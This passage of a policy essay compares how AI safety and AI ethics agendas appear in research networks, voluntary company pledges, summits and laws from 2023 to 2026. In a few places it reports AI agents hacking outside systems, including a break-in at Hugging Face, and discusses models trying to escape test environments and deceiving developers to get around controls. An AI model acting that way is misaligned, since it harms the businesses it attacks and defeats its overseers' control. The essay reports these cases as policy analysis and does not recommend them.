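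Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, including at least 8,327 written by individuals. They also removed near-identical letters from organized campaigns. In one campaign, people in the American animation industry wrote that AI companies had used their work without consent or payment and were now competing with them for clients.

The researchers sensibly left these letters out because earlier research had found that mass campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules. That finding is worse news for the animators than the omission, because they had used the official channel in the form least likely to change anything.

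### A closed circle, or two

Critics also describe the academics in these debates as a closed circle. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how closed it is by looking at co-authorship. They narrowed 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on AI safety or ethics. They labelled each author by the safety and ethics keywords in their papers, then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community.

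The method itself produces part of that figure. Co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords help determine both their labels. If an author has written only two papers, the shared one supplies half the evidence for which community she belongs to. Co-authors will therefore tend to get the same label even if they came from different fields. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but this cannot remove the problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between authors' labels and their papers. They also classed 51% of these authors as mixed, meaning that their papers used keywords from both fields.

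The division is probably real all the same, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two literatures rarely engage with each other's ideas. But Roytburg and Miller's figures do not show that safety researchers in particular were keeping others out, since 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own group.

The co-author map cannot show whether anyone asked to join a paper and was turned down. It leaves out preprints, the form in which all three joint papers appeared. It also leaves out data workers and union officials who have never written a conference paper.

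Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues come closer to explaining how people join the AI safety community. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) traces the community's roots to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. Members find one another through online forums and career advice, build shared knowledge through forecasting, research and prize competitions, and then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations. On this account, a lab employee and an academic may well have shared assumptions before they started work on a joint paper. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as an example of influence by a special interest other than industry.

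Ethics researchers have their own ties to the companies. Birhane and colleagues point out that large technology companies sponsor the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where they published their paper. An ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group of people at the conference, who were very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had.

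All this suggests a less suspicious explanation for the joint papers' small author groups, which is that few people have the expertise and people tend to write with those they already know. This explanation has considerable merit. Few outsiders in 2023 had worked with a frontier model before its release, and Wei and colleagues stress that people in industry often have real expertise. The 2020 paper had 59 authors, so it was hardly the work of a small, closed group.

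The contributors' expertise explains what these papers say about testing much better than it explains why they focus on extreme risks. That expertise also depends partly on the labs, which decide which outsiders may study an unreleased model. Those outsiders are then the obvious people to invite as coauthors on the next paper.

Anderljung and colleagues use aviation, medicines and financial regulation as examples but include no section on labour. A shortage of experts cannot explain the omission, because researchers who study working conditions are easy to find and need no access to secret models. The authors may have thought the subject lay outside their remit, or may not have known anyone who worked on it. Either is more likely than a plan to keep workers out, though the effect on workers is much the same.

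### What taking part would have meant

For outsiders, the timing of an invitation matters as much as getting one. An executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that "the very early stage", before anyone has drafted a law, may be the most important because it determines what the law will look like. The joint papers belong to that stage. Anderljung and colleagues wanted detailed consultation before their proposals took effect, but they had already decided which models and dangers the rules would cover.

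Data workers could have contributed a good deal at the start. Many alignment methods depend on people who compare a model's answers and say which is better. These people know what instructions they receive and how long they have to decide, which matters for judging whether a model has learned the right lesson. They might also have asked for limits on how much violent material one person must look at, and for the freedom to talk about their work. A union would probably have wanted a right to negotiate before an employer installs an AI system. People who have suffered from a faulty system would need a say in what auditors measure, access to the results, and a way to get the system withdrawn, none of which an invitation to comment provides.

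Birhane and colleagues mention the People's AI Action Plan, which American labour, consumer and environmental groups published in response to the White House's plan. They also note that the European Union has relied on civil society to help shape its digital rules, but think industry has had far more influence there.

Hollywood's screenwriters obtained binding rules on AI through their union, the Writers Guild of America. The union went on strike in May 2023, the same month as the one-sentence statement on extinction, over pay and other issues, including AI. Under the contract that ended the 148-day strike, studios cannot require writers to use AI and must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. They also cannot count AI output as source material, which could otherwise reduce a writer's credit and pay.

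The screenwriters had much the same fears as the animators who wrote to the government, but the screenwriters could stop the studios from making programmes. Data workers have little leverage of their own. Many work for contractors, often in a different country from the lab that uses their labels, and a lab can move the work elsewhere. A seat on a standards body would therefore help them more than it would help a screenwriter.

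The contract also shows the limits of this kind of participation. It binds studios, not the labs that build the models, and it protects screenwriters, whose interests are not always the same as the public's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the economic interests of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies, and the education and healthcare industries. Any of them might try to use an AI regulator to protect itself. This is a good reason to hear from several groups with conflicting interests rather than mainly from AI companies. Wei and colleagues add that consultation takes time, which matters when the models may change before it ends. Inviting a few data workers to help plan a joint paper would take much less time than a public consultation on a finished bill.

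## Whose priorities appear in voluntary pledges and summits?

Hollywood's screenwriters won their AI rules in a negotiation they could walk out of. AI companies have made their best-known promises since 2023 to governments, in meetings where workers had no such power and usually no seat. These meetings drew much of the criticism of extreme-risk framing, so it matters what the participants agreed to. Four questions help to find out, and they work for a law as well as for a pledge:

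1. Which harms does it cover?
2. Does it bind anyone, with a penalty for breaking it?
3. Who drafted it?
4. What can a person do under it if an AI system harms them?

A policy can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. For example, a company might promise to fight discrimination but owe nothing to a job applicant whom its model wrongly rejected.

### Seven companies at the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at President Biden's White House. Groups with different concerns highlighted different parts of the list. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, welcomed tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. COSSA, an association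 of American social scientists, highlighted the idea that AI's benefits should not come at the expense of fundamental rights in *White House Secures Commitments from Leading AI Companies for Safer AI Development*.

The text supports both readings. The companies promised to test their models for bias and discrimination as well as for risks involving weapons and hacking. They also promised to discuss effects on fairness in their public reports on new models, and to prioritize research on avoiding harmful bias and protecting privacy. Concern about catastrophe had not pushed present harms out of these pledges.

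The scope of the promises is more open to criticism. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explained, they applied only to future frontier models more powerful than those already available. That left out GPT-4 and every face recognition program and benefits algorithm then in use. On bias, the companies also promised only to test, report and do research. A company could discover that its model ranked job applicants by race, publish the finding, pay for a study and still sell the model without breaking its promises.

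Administration officials worked out the text of the pledge with the companies. It included no penalty for breaking it, although the companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on much the same issues took effect. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can sue a company that deceives its customers, and a broken public promise may count as deception. But it would be hard to prove in court that a company had failed to "prioritize" something.

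People harmed by a model got no right to an explanation, an appeal or compensation. The companies promised bounties or prizes for people who reported weaknesses in their models, but like the bias bounties in the 2020 joint paper, these would pay whoever found the problem rather than the people it harmed.

### Bletchley and the people outside

The British government focused its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 on frontier AI. Three of the four round tables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control, and the fourth covered frontier AI's possible effects on society. In the summit's declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also mentioned fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, but only in a list of issues that needed to be addressed. The declaration created no legal duties, so people harmed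 by AI could not use it to seek redress.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, organised it with two digital-rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Other signatories included the main American and European union federations, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

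Critics of the summit complained that Sunak had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They described it as a closed-door event that focused too much on remote existential risks from systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules. As examples of present harm, they cited people being fired by an algorithm or refused a loan because of their postcode, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and artists and small businesses losing their livelihoods. They argued that dealing with these harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, and they asked to take part in the discussions on equal terms.

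A government spokesperson replied that the summit would bring together governments, academics, industry and civil society. The guest list did include AI Now and Mozilla, but no trade unions. Some of the civil society guests, including AI Now, used the occasion to issue a joint statement calling for regulation to protect the public, and Kamala Harris offered her broader definition of safety. Nick Clegg, who attended for Meta, also warned against letting futuristic predictions crowd out more immediate problems.

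The signatories were right about who was missing. Their complaint about the summit's subject is harder to judge, because a two-day meeting can't cover everything and governments do hold summits on single dangers. The complaint is stronger, though, because the British government had decided in March 2023 to leave the other harms to existing regulators, without a new law.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

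Governments and companies repeatedly changed the focus of their pledges and summits over the next two and a half years, and not always in the direction that critics of extreme-risk framing feared.

| | Harms covered | Binding? | Who drafted it | What a harmed person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Severe risks from frontier models; "societal risks" in general | No; each company sets its own limits | Companies, with the British and South Korean governments | Nothing |
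| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Inequality, effects on work, energy use, concentrated markets | No | Governments | Nothing |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, from February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, loss of control | No; it relies on companies to give it access | British ministers | Nothing; it is not a regulator |
| New Delhi company pledges, February 2026 | Effects on jobs; poor performance in less common languages | No | Companies, with the Indian government | Nothing |

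At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was the most demanding promise AI companies had made to a government so far, though each company would choose its own thresholds.

The companies also repeated much of the 2023 White House list, almost word for word. They again promised to prioritize research on societal risks, but left out the words about bias, discrimination and privacy. They also dropped the promise to report on fairness. "Societal risks" could still include all of these, and nobody has explained the omission, which may have been only abbreviation. Even so, it is the clearest case in these documents of present harms disappearing from a text while the part on extreme risk grew.

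The Paris summit looked like a reversal, because the French hosts put jobs, the environment and public-interest AI on the programme, and dozens of governments signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Much of the vocabulary resembled that of the Bletchley letter. But the declaration was as unenforceable as its predecessor, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. British officials thought the declaration was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security.

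Three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also have a new team to study the criminal use of AI.

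Kyle kept the harms that police and intelligence agencies deal with and dropped bias, which equality campaigners deal with. The harms he kept include fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms with a great many victims, so the decision does not fit its frequent description as a victory for extreme risk over present harms. The timing suggests that ministers wanted to stay close to Washington, where the new administration regarded work on bias as political censorship. This motive is an inference, since ministers gave security as their reason, but it explains the odd pairing of bias with free speech better than fear of runaway AI does.

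India organised the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi around "people, planet and progress". The companies' pledges were modest but practical. They would test models in more languages and cultural settings, and share anonymised information about how people use AI, which could help show its effect on jobs. A labour ministry could use that information, but it would be of no use to a worker whose employer had replaced them with a chatbot.

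After 2023, the summits moved away from catastrophic risk, and growth and investment took up much of the agenda. Binding protections against present harms did not follow, which counts against the claim that extreme-risk framing was the main obstacle to them.

### The accord of September 2026

The American government turned its attention back to AI safety because of the break-ins of 2026. In August it called the largest AI companies to the White House to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. The government kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller labs, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

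On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Six executives signed with him: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord is about 300 words long, according to Beckedahl (2026) in *KI-Weltuntergang wird durch moralisch-bindende Selbstregulierung verhindert*.

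*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December.

| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline agreed in December |
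|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; stop models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
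| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes the problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The harms in the first row are narrower than those of 2023, omitting bias, privacy and working conditions. The list is not entirely speculative, though, because models from three of the signatories had already done what the line about hacking describes.

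One present harm came up at the meeting, but not in the text. Data centres had become unpopular with voters of both parties, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or help reduce energy costs. Present harms can evidently get a president's attention when they affect many people who are about to vote, but data workers abroad and people misidentified by facial recognition do not have that electoral weight.

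The companies largely wrote the accord themselves. Zuckerberg told reporters that the leaders had drafted a list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies will also write the details, since they agreed to meet regularly and set standards together. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, objects that this leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*).

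Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he left out the FTC, the agency best placed to hold a company to a public promise. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, though he did not say who would sit on it.

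Suppose an auditor finds that a lab's monitoring misses half of its models' attempts to leave their test environment, and reports this to the board committee responsible for making sure the lab fixes the problem. If the committee postpones the repair until after a product launch, the lab has broken its pledge but faces no penalty, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government, the public or the businesses that the models might attack.

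The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Beckedahl sarcastically calls this the accord's most beautiful sentence. The companies of 2023 had presented their promises as a bridge to regulation, whereas those of 2026 say only that regulation might make sense one day. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". But Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done.

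People harmed by a model get nothing from the accord and have to rely on the courts, as some already do. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, brought under a Californian law against computer intrusion. The lawyers argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its agents acted on their own. The suit turns Ringer's complaint about laundered responsibility into a legal claim, and it uses existing law, as Gebru recommends. One of the two groups behind it is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose concerns are closer to those of the safety camp. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

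### The same complaint from both sides

Gebru predictably objected that self-policing under the accord helps company heads escape existing law. Others with different concerns also distrusted self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the harm to Americans. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing because the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Pascal was thinking of harm that Americans already suffer, and Jia of more capable models.

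Foreign-policy specialists also argued that the White House accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it (Atlantic Council, *What could make AI self-regulation work?*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety had supported the 2023 pledges partly in the hope that binding measures would follow, but in 2026 its newsletter was still covering voluntary ones. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the issue that covered the accord, also introduced Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

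Not everyone objected. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the commitment in many ways a positive step that leaves some questions open. But the defenders of self-regulation here come from neither of the two research communities.

The safety camp's demand for a halt to frontier development has also spread to civil society. Ethics researchers attacked the March 2023 letter that proposed the halt, but more than 60 civil society organisations and experts have since called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, as reported in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

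Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares four open letters from July to October 2026 and finds that independent oversight appears in all of them. Employees of frontier labs signed one, *Pacing the Frontier*, which by then had 1,386 signatories. Another came from organisations that test AI systems and want standardised, enforced conditions for outside evaluation. Researchers at two American think tanks wrote a third. The fourth came from 84 academics, technical experts and civil society groups, mostly from outside Europe and North America, who asked for oversight based on human rights.

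Pielemeier directs the organisation that co-led this last letter, so he has an interest in finding allies. He acknowledges, though, that few people signed more than one letter and that the groups worked at about the same time without coordinating. Their priorities also differ. The lab employees addressed the American government and worried about competition between companies and countries. The human-rights group blamed the same competition for worsening social and economic inequality and overwhelming regulators.

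A shared dislike of self-policing would therefore be enough to support a law that makes audits compulsory, but it would not settle whether the auditors have to look at pay and discrimination.

### How much came from the joint papers?

The 2023 pledges resemble the joint papers most closely. Brundage and colleagues had recommended red-team exercises, bounties and sharing information about incidents. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had proposed tests for many of the same dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues published their definition of frontier AI about two weeks before the companies made their pledges about "frontier" models.

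Two weeks is too short, however, for a paper to have shaped a text that officials and companies had to negotiate. Harris had met the heads of four AI companies in early May, and security engineers had used red teams and bug bounties for years before anyone suggested them for AI. More likely, people at the same few companies put the same ideas into both the papers and the pledges, which would fit the critics' picture of a small circle.

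Careers provide a firmer link. Jade Leung, who co-wrote all three joint papers, left OpenAI for the British institute and became its chief technology officer. Bengio and Christiano, who both worked on the evaluation paper, advised the taskforce that became the institute. The institute's tests for hacking and dangerous biological knowledge are much like those the paper proposed. The Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous also resembles the paper's advice, but Anthropic had adopted a policy with similar thresholds in September 2023, so the companies could have followed that instead.

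The 2026 accord draws much less on the papers. Of its four layers, only outside auditing was central to them. Large public companies use the same four layers to check their accounts: internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In 2019, the FTC fined Meta $5 billion over its handling of personal data and imposed a version of this arrangement, with an outside assessor and an independent board committee on privacy. Nobody has shown that the executives copied that order, and the accord lacks the part that allows the government to take a company to court.

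The papers are hard to blame for what changed between 2023 and 2026, because their text stayed the same. American pledges mentioned bias under Biden but not under Trump, and Britain's institute dropped the subject soon after Trump returned to office. Money may also have played some part. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political fund that supports Trump, but he opposed new AI rules anyway, so the donation proves little about the accord.

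Company interest shows more clearly in what the pledges leave out. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences, which no pledge could have included because only a government can issue them. But they also asked for whistleblower protection, which the pledges omit even though a company can promise it as easily as a board committee. The signatories had particular reason to consider it on 29 September, when, Basu notes, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

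## Whose priorities appear in laws and bills?

Whistleblower protection has been law in California since January 2026, but the 2026 accord omits it. Legislators can also fine companies, open their records and let injured people sue, so statutes are better evidence than pledges of which harms governments are prepared to act on. The four questions about harms, penalties, drafting and redress also apply to statutes. Critics of these laws have mostly responded to a particular bill or code and seldom to joint papers, although two joint-paper authors helped write one of the codes.

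### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's order of October 2023 covered both agendas, but the new duties it put on private companies mainly served the extreme-risk one. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had discussed three months earlier. The companies also had to report how they guarded the model against theft and the results of their safety tests.

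On workers and civil rights, Biden mostly instructed his own departments. The Department of Labor had to publish principles that employers were free to ignore, and the attorney general had to report on AI in criminal justice. In March 2024 the White House budget office went further and told federal agencies to check for discrimination in AI systems that affect people's rights, and to offer human review of decisions against them. That could help someone refused a benefit by an agency, but not someone turned down by a private employer's software. The reason for this gap is legal as well as political, because a president needs Congress to create new rights against employers.

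Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending both the reporting duty for large models and the sections on bias. That April, his budget office replaced the instructions to agencies but kept human review and appeals for decisions with serious effects, so one protection against present harms outlasted the main rule on extreme risk.

### California's threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier models, in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack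 or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

If a hiring model wrongly rejected 100,000 women, nobody would die or lose property, so the definition would exclude the harm at any scale. If another model, acting alone, cheated 100,000 pensioners out of $1,000 each, the crime would be on the list as theft by false pretence, but the total loss of $100 million would be a tenth of the threshold.

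Most of the duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

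SB 53 makes a company's safety promises enforceable but lets the company write them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The law is also weak on catastrophic risk, its own subject. OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Another reporting category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents did that.

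The law's new whistleblower rights cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can sue a company that retaliates and recover their legal fees. Contractors, who include many data workers, are not covered. Members of the public may report an incident, but the emergency office need not review their reports. Unions did get three of the 14 seats on a body that will plan a public computing cluster, if the legislature funds it.

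Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments brought it largely into line with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's financial regulator will run it and has broad power to write further rules. SB 53 gives California's emergency office a much narrower power, to accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of the state's own. The RAISE Act also keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

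### What a refused tenant can do

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are unusual among state AI laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which deal with subjects such as bias and discrimination. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen in California alone, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

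Some laws on present harms let the people affected bring claims themselves. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated discriminatory use of AI in hiring as a civil-rights violation, so a rejected applicant can complain to the state and eventually sue. A California law on companion chatbots requires precautions against suicide and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Connecticut's law gives dismissed workers information but does not restore their jobs. Employers who give official notice of mass layoffs there must now disclose whether AI was involved, as Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

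Colorado's 2024 AI Act was more ambitious. It would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions to take reasonable steps to avoid algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which begins in January 2027.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, lists what legislators removed from the law: the duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. EPIC was criticizing the amending bill, not extreme-risk framing.

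The summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that some useful rights remain, for example when a landlord refuses a tenant after screening software gives her a low score.

1. The landlord must tell her that it uses such software when she first deals with it.
2. Within 30 days of refusing her, it must explain the software's role in plain language.
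3. She can ask for the personal data it used and correct mistakes, such as an eviction that belongs to someone with the same name.
4. She can ask for a person to review the decision.

If the landlord ignores her, she cannot sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, he must first give the landlord 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. She can still sue under older laws against discrimination, but without impact assessments she will find it harder to show that the software disadvantages people like her.

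| Law | Harm covered | Who enforces it | What a harmed person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses | Attorney general | Report an incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Financial regulator and attorney general | No new claim for compensation |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse decisions on jobs, housing, credit, education, health care, insurance and public services | Attorney general | Get an explanation, correct data, ask for human review |
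| Illinois hiring law | Discrimination at work | State human-rights agency and courts | Complain, then sue |
| California chatbot law | Suicide and harm to children from companion chatbots | Injured users, through the courts | Sue for damages |

None of these laws would have helped Kimberlee Williams, even if she had lived in a state that had one. Arrests are not among the decisions Colorado's law covers, and the other laws cover different harms.

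### Europe postpones one half

The European Union's AI Act contains both agendas. Companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, must manage risks, check their data for bias and keep a person in charge. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. In a rule directly relevant to Williams's case, at least two competent people must confirm a face recognition match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt the police.

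Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the EU AI Act. They must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, its maker must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due a year later, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Officials had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. But the rules that would most help rejected job applicants were delayed by 16 months, while the rules for the most powerful models stayed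 on schedule.

The bans, however, do address present harms. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited companies from scraping faces off the internet to build recognition databases, and from reading workers' emotions in most circumstances. The Omnibus added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. Politicians had just postponed the broad duties on discrimination, but they were willing to forbid a present harm that voters found disgusting and few respectable companies wanted to defend.

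Under the EU AI Act, people harmed by AI can complain to a regulator, and some can demand an explanation of a decision made using a high-risk system, but the Act gives them no compensation. A proposed directive would have made it easier for them to sue, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. A revised EU law on defective products will cover software from 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury and damaged property, but not for discrimination.

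### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the best place to look for the joint papers' influence on law. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their legal duties. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, including Bengio and Anderljung, who have both co-authored joint papers.

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. By the third draft, in March 2025, it had moved to a list of additional risks that companies might consider. Civil-society groups objected that this made fundamental rights optional, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also protested. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group,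 left the drafting process that month, complaining about the industry's influence and weak protection for reliable information.

The final version of July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, so the objectors won a partial concession. But a company has much more freedom to decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model than to decide the same about cyberattacks.

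The drafters had a respectable legal argument for putting discrimination under the Act's high-risk rules. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and less capable models can also discriminate. But the EU then postponed the high-risk rules, so people who suffer discrimination had to wait longer for the law that was supposed to address it. This is an example of the critics' complaint about documents that leave present harms for others to deal with.

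The drafts show what changed, but they are weaker evidence about who was responsible. The list of drafters includes people who worked on the joint papers, but neither the list nor the drafts show that Bengio or Anderljung wanted discrimination moved. Bengio was in charge of technical measures for reducing risks, a different group was in charge of identifying them, and companies lobbied throughout.

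### Congress in late 2026

The federal government has enacted very little on either agenda. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses a present harm. The act criminalizes publishing intimate pictures of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

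Bills on both subjects have since accumulated. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Present-harm bills had also stalled. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists a bill against AI impersonation for fraud that had not advanced past introduction.

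The most serious bills on frontier models began with the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. It would also have blocked state laws on model development for three years.

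Industry, civil-society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety-focused Alliance for Secure AI, told reporters that states had already done far more for child safety and consumer protection (ArcaMax). He was defending laws on present harms against a bill on catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety advocates want to draw attention away from those harms.

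In July the sponsors turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the act's aims as audits, transparency, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and the list does not include layoffs. The sponsors may have meant to deal with workers in another bill, but they moved the extreme-risk provision first.

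*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that Congress had by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
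- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how quickly capabilities grow.

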